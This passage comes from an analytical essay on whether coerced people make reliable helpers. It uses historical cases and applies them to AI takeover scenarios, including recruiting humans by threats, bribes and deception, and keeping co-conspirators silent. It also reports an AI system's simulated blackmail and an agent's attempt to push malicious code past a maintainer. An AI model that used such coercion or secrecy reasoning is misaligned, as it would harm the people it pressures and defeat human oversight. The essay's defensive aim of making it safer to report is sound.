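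| Foreign workers in Germany | Hunger, punishment | Up to 5 years or so | Mostly | Nobody | Unknown | Unknown | 1 recorded act a year per 735 workers | 10–20% below Germans (skilled French farm workers) | German workers |
| Gulag prisoners | Hunger, isolation cells | Years | In principle, but clerks faked figures | Nobody | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Output less than half that of free workers | Free workers, many of them barely free |
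| Scam-compound workers | Beating, debt, resale | Months or longer | Money yes, messages partly | People abroad, but often not local police | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The counts out of five and seven cover a few documented men and are not rates. There are no failure rates for tiger kidnapping, although it has some of the most detailed stories.

### Visible tasks

Threats should work better when the principal can see whether the helper has done the job. Cotton pickers and bank employees fit this pattern, and so do the 222 Colombian mayors who resigned within two months, since resignations are public. Police informants fit it too, because frightened people can most easily invent information when police can't check it.

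The officials who reported how much earth Gulag brigades dug helped to fake the figures, even though anyone with a measuring rod could have checked them. Work that is easy to measure can still be misreported if the people who check it have a reason to lie.

Checking a coerced helper's work helps prevent slacking, but a helper can do a visible job perfectly and still report it. The Germans wrote the radio operators' messages and listened to them go out, yet Lauwers still sent London a warning by leaving out a security check the Germans didn't know should be there. The Ulster Bank official delivered the cash exactly as the gang had ordered, after telling his manager.

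The reliability of coerced people may differ more between watched and unwatched work than the cases suggest. Principals mostly gave them work that a guard could watch, and some avoided anything else, like the Soviet commanders near Leningrad who feared that their men would slip away during an attack. When principals did compel people to work unsupervised, they probably chose the people and tasks they trusted most.

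### Somebody safe to tell

The Ulster Bank official's employer called the police, who kept out of sight. Workers in the scam compounds had watched local officers collect payments from their captors, and the best-known leaks went to journalists and human rights groups abroad. Both cases fit the idea that people inform more when they have someone safe to tell.

The two Northern Bank officials do not fit this pattern, since they had colleagues all around them and still waited to raise the alarm until the gang had let everyone go. An honest police force was little use to them if a police car in the wrong street might get a hostage killed. Lauwers, by contrast, could reach his own service in secret and did so repeatedly, but London explained his warnings away.

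Helpers are probably more likely to inform when they have a safe authority to tell, but only if they can reach it without the principal noticing. Informing hurts the principal only if the authority believes the report. This evidence all comes from individual stories. Ireland might have provided a proper test, because its banks and police agreed a reporting protocol during a run of kidnappings, but the official figures don't show how many employees told anyone before the handover.

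### Time

Long service gives people more chances to leave. Caroli cooperated with MI5 for about four months before he tied up his guard. But people do not leave at a steady rate. Among the females in the Ugandan survey, 46 per cent were out of the LRA within two weeks. Suppose the LRA released half of these and the other half, 23 per cent of the total, escaped. If 23 per cent of those remaining had escaped every two weeks, only about one in 900 would have been left after a year, but 16 per cent stayed longer than that. Those who could escape easily seem to have left early, and the others were presumably better guarded, more frightened or more attached to the group.

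Hempel asked the Stasi's informants both why they had joined and why they were still working, and their reasons had changed. Pressure was a main reason for joining for 23.4 per cent but a main reason for continuing for only 12.6 per cent, while moral duty rose from 49.1 to 70.4 per cent. (The figure he gives elsewhere for pressure, 45.5 per cent, is higher because it also counts people for whom it was a minor reason.) Since the same people answered both questions, frightened informants leaving can't explain the change. Faulty memory or a wish to sound loyal to the secret police might explain it. Hempel wrote that he had not been able to investigate the causes.

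His study also included people who had once refused to work for the Stasi. After he interviewed them, 27.5 per cent agreed to cooperate. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have found it harder to refuse the secret police a second time.

Rebel armies seem to offer a broader test. Gates (2017), in *Membership matters*, reports that groups relying on coerced recruits kept their members at least as well as groups of volunteers. He thinks guarding everyone indefinitely would take too many resources, so these groups have to change what their recruits want. At first recruits only comply, then they learn a role, and some eventually adopt the group's norms as their own.

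Gates illustrates this with four groups, including the LRA. About three in four of the people the LRA tried to keep escaped. Both findings could be true if volunteers also desert in large numbers, or if the LRA lost most recruits early and kept the rest.

His comparison may not show the effect of coercion itself, for two reasons. First, groups that cannot punish deserters may never attempt forced recruitment, or may collapse when they do. Sawyer and Andrews argue in *Rebel recruitment and retention in civil conflict* that forced recruitment requires a credible threat to punish desertion, which would explain why relatively strong groups often use it. Second, the coerced recruits are younger. In Beber and Blattman's data on African rebel groups, every group that recruited by force also used child soldiers, on average two to three times as many as the other groups did. In the LRA, children stayed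 longer than adults, so some of the loyalty of abducted fighters may be due to their age.

The total number who have left grows over time, but the evidence does not show that the rate of leaving rises, and in the LRA that rate fell steeply.

### Complicity

Principals often try to keep helpers by giving them something to hide. The LRA forced recruits to kill, and scam gangs pay captives to bring in their friends. Deniss Metsavas, the Estonian officer, is probably another example. Russian intelligence recruited him with a false rape allegation, but once he had passed on military secrets he had a real crime to hide, and he went on spying for about a decade.

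Others were deeply complicit and left anyway. Everyone who told the Ugandan researchers about a forced killing had come home. The Bank of Ireland employee had just emptied his own branch when he walked into a police station. Metsavas faced prison, but the bank employee could hope for sympathy, and LRA fighters who heard about the amnesty could hope for a pardon. Complicity therefore seems to hold people by making their prospects worse if they leave, and much of that harm comes from courts and neighbours rather than the principal. The Cambodian authorities add to it when they detain people who get out of the compounds.

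Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, and the LRA data can't be used to measure it, because people who stayed longer also had more time to become complicit.

### Added rewards

Officials at Norilsk believed that wages and early release made prisoners work harder, and the camp's managers kept asking for more generous terms for them. At Monowitz, camp money that could not buy food had very little effect. Scam workers' bonuses often go back to the gang through the compound's own shops and casinos. Rewards seem to have worked when the helper needed them and trusted the principal to pay them.

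Most of this evidence is managers' opinions of their own schemes, and the Stasi survey gives some reason to doubt them. Hempel found that 44.6 per cent of the roughly 56 informants for whom pressure was still a main motive were also working for personal advantage, yet the group as a whole performed worse than average. He did not compare those who had both motives with those driven only by fear, so the advantages may have improved performance without raising it to the average.

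Rewards also affect who joins, as two studies of armed groups show. In *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (2015), opportunities to loot made fighters who had joined for economic reasons less likely to defect. But *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* argues that groups able to offer quick rewards fill up with opportunists who care little about the group's long-term goals. Rewarding captives avoids this problem because captives, like the prisoners at Norilsk, did not come for the reward. Adding a reward to a threat may therefore improve work more reliably than recruiting with the reward alone.

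### Which failures the record can measure

The best-supported failure of coerced helpers is that they do less than they could, and especially that they show less initiative and care. Stasi handlers rated frightened informants worst on initiative. Soviet soldiers from heavily repressed places won fewer medals for bravery. Burkett's coerced agents did just enough to avoid punishment. In Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment, people threatened with a fine returned less money than people the investor had chosen not to threaten. These sources have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible.

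Coercion reduced the amount of routine work less than it reduced care and initiative. Skilled French farm workers produced almost as much as Germans, and cotton planters may have got more work out of enslaved people than they could have by paying wages. Gulag prisoners produced far less, but they were also hungry and often ill. The evidence about care is thinner than the evidence about initiative, and some of it is Fenoaltea's reasoning about which jobs masters gave to slaves.

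Sabotage is the least measured outcome. The figure is unknown in 11 of the 12 cases, and the figure for the twelfth comes from a German security official who could count only the acts his office had noticed. The small number of recorded acts is therefore almost no evidence that sabotage was rare.

The evidence on informing falls in between. It includes convincing accounts of how people informed, but apart from the Stasi's ratings for secrecy, almost nothing in it resembles a rate.

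### Tasks that threats can and cannot get done

Coerced helpers are generally unreliable when the principal needs judgement, truthful information or years of silence, but they can be reliable enough when it needs a single act that it can see or a large amount of simple work. Unreliability also matters less when the principal can replace people. The LRA lost most of its abductees and still had an army, while Giskes thought that one control group landed without his knowledge could have ended his whole operation.

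The same person can be reliable in one respect and not in another. Lauwers sent the Germans' messages competently for months while trying to tell London that they were false, so a principal who judged him by his transmissions would have rated him highly.

Paid helpers did worse in several cases. The Tesla employee reported an offer of $1 million, while the coerced Northern Bank officials kept quiet all day. People are freer to report an offer than a threat, so a principal who must approach many people probably runs a higher risk of exposure with bribes. The arsonists paid to burn the London warehouse broadcast the fire live. On the cotton plantations, most freed families refused to work in gangs for wages.

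Hempel found that Stasi informants who kept working under pressure tended to behave worse, as did those who continued for personal advantage, though that second link was weaker. Those who continued out of moral duty tended to behave well and steadily. However, *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* finds that ideological fighters become more likely to switch sides or demobilise when their group departs from its principles, much as Whittaker Chambers did after Stalin's purges.

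## AI takeover plans that depend on compelled people

Writers who imagine an AI system seizing power usually give it human helpers, at least at first. Most mention threats as one way to get that help. If their scenarios depended on threats, the record of coerced informants, soldiers and labourers would be a good reason to doubt them.

### What the scenarios assume about human help

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He estimated that the computers used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. People could still switch those computers off, so he supposed that the copies would get human allies to rent property for them. He wrote that they could recruit these allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail, other threats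 and genuine promises.

Karnofsky suggests that AIs could use threats in particular against political leaders and the heads of companies that run a lot of AI. These people would be unusually hard to coerce in secret, because they have bodyguards, know whom to call, and would probably have to keep cooperating for months. Even FARC, when it threatened Colombian mayors, got fewer than half of them to resign within two months.

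In one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), people lose control to a misaligned system called Agent-5, which wins officials over with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. Blackmail comes up once, in brackets, as something Agent-5 may do to a stubborn official when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. In 2028 people who have lost their jobs flock to new factory zones for "eye-popping salaries", and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year the factories make a million robots a month. A successor system kills almost everyone in 2030, when it no longer needs human workers. Those workers were paid helpers whose employer had deceived them about its purpose.

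Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book's online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, says an AI could get help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking". The book also tells the story of a fictional system called Sable. According to SuperSummary's commercial study guide to the book, blackmail is one of several ways Sable might get its first computers. Most of its human help comes from bribed researchers, lonely people it has befriended, and intermediaries.

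Later in that story Sable secretly causes an epidemic, and the survivors give it every available chip because only Sable can design their cures. They are in a similar position to Zimmerman's islander, whose employer made sure nobody could build a boat. But Sable threatens nobody, and the survivors don't know that it caused the disease, so they are deceived rather than coerced.

Threats matter even less in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on its own *AI 2027*. Agent-4, the scenario's misaligned system, approaches the leaders of several dozen countries, offers them technology, and argues that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance.

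In both of the group's stories, a whistleblower leaks a memo about the system's misalignment to the *New York Times*. In *AI 2027*, the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using the system. In the 2026 story, which assumes a somewhat more competent government, the president has the company shut the system down, though Chinese hackers have already stolen a copy. The AI had not threatened either whistleblower, but the effect of a leak depends on who receives it, as it did when London ignored Lauwers's warnings.

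Threats play only a minor part in all four scenarios. Proving that coerced helpers are unreliable would therefore remove one item from Karnofsky's list and barely affect the others.

### Trading with people or taking from them

These stories assume that a misaligned system would eventually take whatever it wanted. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) examines when taking would benefit such a system. He imagines a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc that people own. It can either buy the zinc or steal it.

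In the first version of Thompson's model, governments can still punish theft. They lose something by punishing, so they do it only if they would lose more by letting the theft pass. When that is the case, an AI system that wants zinc expects to be punished for stealing it and buys it instead. Thompson says the same reasoning applies if the system wants human labour, or if it would use force, fraud or blackmail to get what it wants.

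This assumes that people always find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stealing zinc is worth 100 to the system if it goes undetected, buying it is worth 50, and being caught and punished is worth −100. If people discover the theft with probability r, stealing is worth 100(1 − r) − 100r on average, so buying is better when r exceeds 25 per cent. Secret coercion is harder to spot than missing zinc, so the chance of discovering it depends heavily on whether the victims report it.

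Thompson then makes the system too strong to punish. In one version, people can move to the territory of a rival system. In another they are trapped, but they produce less if the system takes everything. In both, it can take everything now (worth S) and get little afterwards (s), or take a moderate share (T) in every period. It prefers the moderate share if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next period compared with this one. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, it holds back when δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

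In the bleakest version, the system has only one chance to take anything. People can then refuse to produce more than they need to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. To get more, the system has to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the system nor leave, and that the system is impatient.

He treats enslavement as a case of the trapped version. A patient owner would feed, educate and look after its slaves if that raised their output, so its self-interest would protect them from "gratuitous cruelty". The history of forced labour partly supports this, since American slaveholders had more reason to keep people alive than I.G. Farben did. But their self-interest did not protect enslaved people from profitable cruelty, such as whipping.

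The argument also depends on the system losing income when it takes everything, but s need not fall much if machines can do the work. If s is 90 in the example, taking everything is better no matter how patient the system is. Thompson replies that even a system that makes zinc better than people do might leave the job to them and spend its effort on something more valuable. This standard argument for trade works as long as people produce more than the land and energy they use could yield otherwise, which is no longer true by the end of *AI 2027*.

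### How many people can keep a secret

The strongest systems Thompson describes don't need secrecy, but a system that people could still switch off would need its helpers to stay silent. If each of n coerced helpers independently informs on it with probability p, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that each helper informs | 5 helpers | 20 helpers | 50 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
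| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

If each helper is 95 per cent likely to stay silent, a group of 14 is more likely than not to include an informer. A report endangers the plan only if the authorities act on it. If each of 20 helpers has a 10 per cent chance of informing but the authorities act on only half of the reports, each has a 5 per cent chance of triggering a response, and there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them does.

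The historical record doesn't provide a value for p. The closest figure comes from frightened Stasi recruits, roughly 5 per cent of whom had poor ratings for secrecy, but these recruits had hardly anyone they could safely tell.

Secrecy also becomes harder to keep over time. If each of 20 helpers has a 0.5 per cent chance of informing in any month, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is about 30 per cent. The formula also leaves out people who refuse to help. If half the people the principal threatens refuse, it has to approach 40 to get 20 helpers. If each of the 20 refusers has a 30 per cent chance of telling someone, the chance that all of them keep quiet is below one in a thousand.

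These figures all assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful. Coerced helpers of one principal face similar threats, hear similar news and mostly have the same police to call. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they all trust the authorities and each independently informs with probability 10 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance that none of them trusts the authorities and nobody informs. Each helper's average chance of informing is still 5 per cent, but the chance that 20 people all stay silent rises from 36 to 56 per cent, and for 50 people it rises from 8 to about 50 per cent. However many helpers there are, it never falls below half, because half the time nobody informs.

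Because coerced helpers share circumstances, if they do report, several may also do so at around the same time. That should make their reports harder to dismiss, since an official can blame one strange story on a hoax or a breakdown, but will struggle to do the same with six similar stories from people who have never met. Shared circumstances can also change quickly, as they did when the amnesty broadcasts reached Kony's fighters.

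### Help before a takeover and help after it

Before a takeover, a person threatened by an AI can go to the police, an employer or a journalist, and somebody can still disconnect the system. After a complete takeover, nobody is left who could act on a report, so the only remaining risks to the AI are that coerced people leave, sabotage the work or do it badly.

Foreign workers in wartime Germany, who had nowhere to run, are the closest comparison to people living under an AI system that had already won. But the workers knew that armies were fighting to defeat Germany, and prisoners at Dora sabotaged rockets partly because the outcome of the war was still open. People under such an AI system would not have that reason to resist, though some might do so out of despair or principle.

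In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long the system would need people, and how many. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could mine, build and repair everything they need without people. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20. He has watched delivery robots and driverless cars spread far more slowly than their prototypes led people to expect.

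Cotra and Lee agree that there could be an earlier stage in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do as an AI tells them. Cotra thinks thousands of people working alongside millions of robots might be enough. Lee thinks the number would be much higher, perhaps tens of millions, because jobs that only people can do are scattered around the world and need someone on site, as at a mine in Chile.

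Lee doubts that people would put up with such an arrangement, or at least hopes they wouldn't. But millions of people put up with worse in Germany and the Gulag, although they did not do all of the work well. If AI systems took over while chip factories still relied on what Lee calls tacit knowledge, meaning the unwritten know-how of the people who run particular machines, the systems would depend on coerced helpers for work that takes care and is hard to check. Lee thinks that if every worker in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

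Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on that knowledge, because automating chip production is so profitable, or that the systems will work it out by trial and error. If she is right, the remaining human jobs would be tasks like lifting and placing parts in view of a camera, which is the kind of work where threats have been most effective.

If an AI system needed only a thousand people, losing 50 would set it back, and any group that stopped work together could bargain with it, as in Thompson's version, where people withhold their output. With tens of millions, it could treat individuals as replaceable, as the Lord's Resistance Army did, but it would have to control people nearly everywhere.

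### What an AI principal changes

Watching people is the part of coercion that software could make much cheaper. The Gulag needed more and more guards, and its clerks still faked the output figures. A system that watched every worker through a camera would need fewer guards and could do without clerks. For a while, though, coerced helpers would still have to install and repair the cameras.

An AI system could also reach far more people than any gang, and in their own languages. But each person it contacts might report it, which is a drawback if it needs secrecy.

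An AI attempting a takeover would have no body, at least at first. The gang that robbed the Northern Bank could threaten violence credibly because it had armed men in its victims' homes. An AI without robots could threaten to expose a secret or empty a bank account, but to make a credible threat of violence it would need people willing to carry it out, and any of them might reveal the plan. Many people could live with having a secret exposed, and that threat weakens when attitudes change, as American counterintelligence officers saw with blackmail over homosexuality.

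An AI's promises would also be harder to believe. In the earlier comparison of obeying with reporting, a helper saw a 10 per cent chance of suffering the harm even if she obeyed, so reporting was the better choice only if it had more than a 70 per cent chance of ending the threat. But someone who understands that she is helping a machine seize power may well think that she and her family will eventually suffer for it. If she puts the chance of that at 70 per cent, reporting is the better choice as long as it has more than a 10 per cent chance of ending the threat.

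Thompson suggests that a powerful system might bind itself, for example to a fixed tax, so that people would trust it enough to produce more. Karnofsky imagines a system promising its allies better treatment once it is in charge. Nobody could enforce either promise after a takeover. Giskes's promise to Lauwers and the Gulag's release credits both proved worthless to many of the prisoners who had relied on them. Kidnappers can build a reputation through insurers, but a principal working in secret can't publicise the promises it has kept.

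An AI that has no physical presence and is planning something terrible seems less able than a gang to coerce someone who knows the plan. Better monitoring would help the AI mostly after it had taken over.

But an AI system could also get help without threats, by hiring, persuading or deceiving people, and eventually it could use machines instead. Someone who rents out a warehouse to what looks like an ordinary company has nothing to report. These methods can fail too, since people offered bribes can report them, believers like Chambers change their minds, and a deceived person who discovers the truth may go to the police. Still, evidence about coerced helpers offers limited comfort, because the scenarios mostly involve other ways of getting human help.

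### What AI systems have done so far

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can already hire people. Blaze Media's *AI bots are hiring humans now. Next stop* (2026), an opinion column, describes RentAHuman.ai, a website where agents post tasks and people bid to do them for small payments. One listing offered a dollar for following a social media account. Another paid $100 for a photograph of the worker holding a sign that said an AI had paid for it. The site's founder used the $100 listing to promote his product, so it is unclear how many of the tasks came from AI systems rather than from people advertising such systems.

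*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent with a payment card and access to a labour-hire platform could pay people to take part in crimes. The cases of young men who started fires for strangers on Telegram suggest that some people would accept, but that their work would be careless and the police would catch many of them.

People also do things for AI systems without pay. The If Anyone Builds It supplement says that when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, large numbers of users demanded it back, though the model had flattered people without trying to recruit supporters. The supplement also says that an AI language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These people were persuaded or deceived, and what they did required little sacrifice.

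AI systems have made threats in simulated tests. In one that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites, a system threatened to reveal a user's affair, but a test like that can't show whether a real person would have given in.

The most relevant incident so far happened in late July 2026, during a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute. According to *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to convince the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code, but failed because of human vigilance. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and reviewing strangers' code is part of a maintainer's job. The agent also relied on persuasion, so the case is weak evidence of how a maintainer would respond to a threat.

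AI control is the field that designs safeguards meant to work even if an AI system is misaligned. These safeguards often rely on human reviewers, whom their designers often treat as scarce but dependable. The same paper criticises this assumption, arguing that an AI might try to influence the reviewers. If so, the people who check what AI systems do are the most likely to need a safe way to report pressure.

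### Making it safer to inform

A duress code is meant to let coerced people raise the alarm as discreetly as the Ulster Bank official did. The code is a word, a number or a deliberate mistake that looks normal to the person making the threat but tells the recipient "I am being forced". Lauwers used one correctly when he left out his security check, and its failure shows that recipients need to decide in advance how they will respond.

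False alarms make that decision harder. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 1 per cent of them give the duress signal by mistake each year, and one person a year gives it because of a real threat. Only one alarm in 11 is then genuine. If every alarm brings in armed police, managers will soon look for innocent explanations, as SOE's Dutch section did. The company could avoid this with a less disruptive first response, such as delaying whatever the employee has just approved and having someone check on them in person. Requiring two people for any dangerous action, as banks do with vaults, would help too.

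Immunity matters most to people who have already done something wrong under threat. In the earlier example, a threatened woman's expected loss from obeying is 30. If reporting has an 80 per cent chance of ending a threatened loss of 100, her expected loss from reporting is 20, so she reports. But if she has already obeyed once and expects a punishment equal to a loss of 30 for it, her expected loss from reporting rises to 50, and she keeps obeying. With immunity, she would report. Cambodia instead detained trafficked scam workers, which gave their captors a way to frighten the others.

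If coerced helpers were offered immunity, willing helpers could claim that someone had forced them. Limiting immunity to people who report before the harm happens, or before investigators come to them, would reduce this problem, because a willing helper would usually have to give up the scheme to qualify. The limit would also exclude some people who were too frightened to report in time, so courts would still have to weigh coercion afterwards. An offer of immunity is also useless to people who haven't heard of it or think it is a trick. LRA commanders told their fighters that the amnesty was a trick.

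Someone threatened by an AI system may not have a safe way to report it. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned system runs its own company's cybersecurity, so an employee there could not safely report it by company email. A reporting line would need to run on separate equipment or go through someone employees can meet in person. It should also lead to somebody outside the company, because managers racing a competitor have a reason to ignore bad news.

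Above all, somebody has to answer the reports that helpers send. Muzahir wrote to many organisations from inside the scam compound before one reporter replied. Organisations can test this by sending practice reports at random times and recording how long a useful reply takes. In the example of 20 helpers who each have a 10 per cent chance of informing, acting on 90 per cent of reports instead of half would cut the chance that no report leads to a response from 36 per cent to about 15 per cent. More people would probably also use a reporting line if they knew it got answered.
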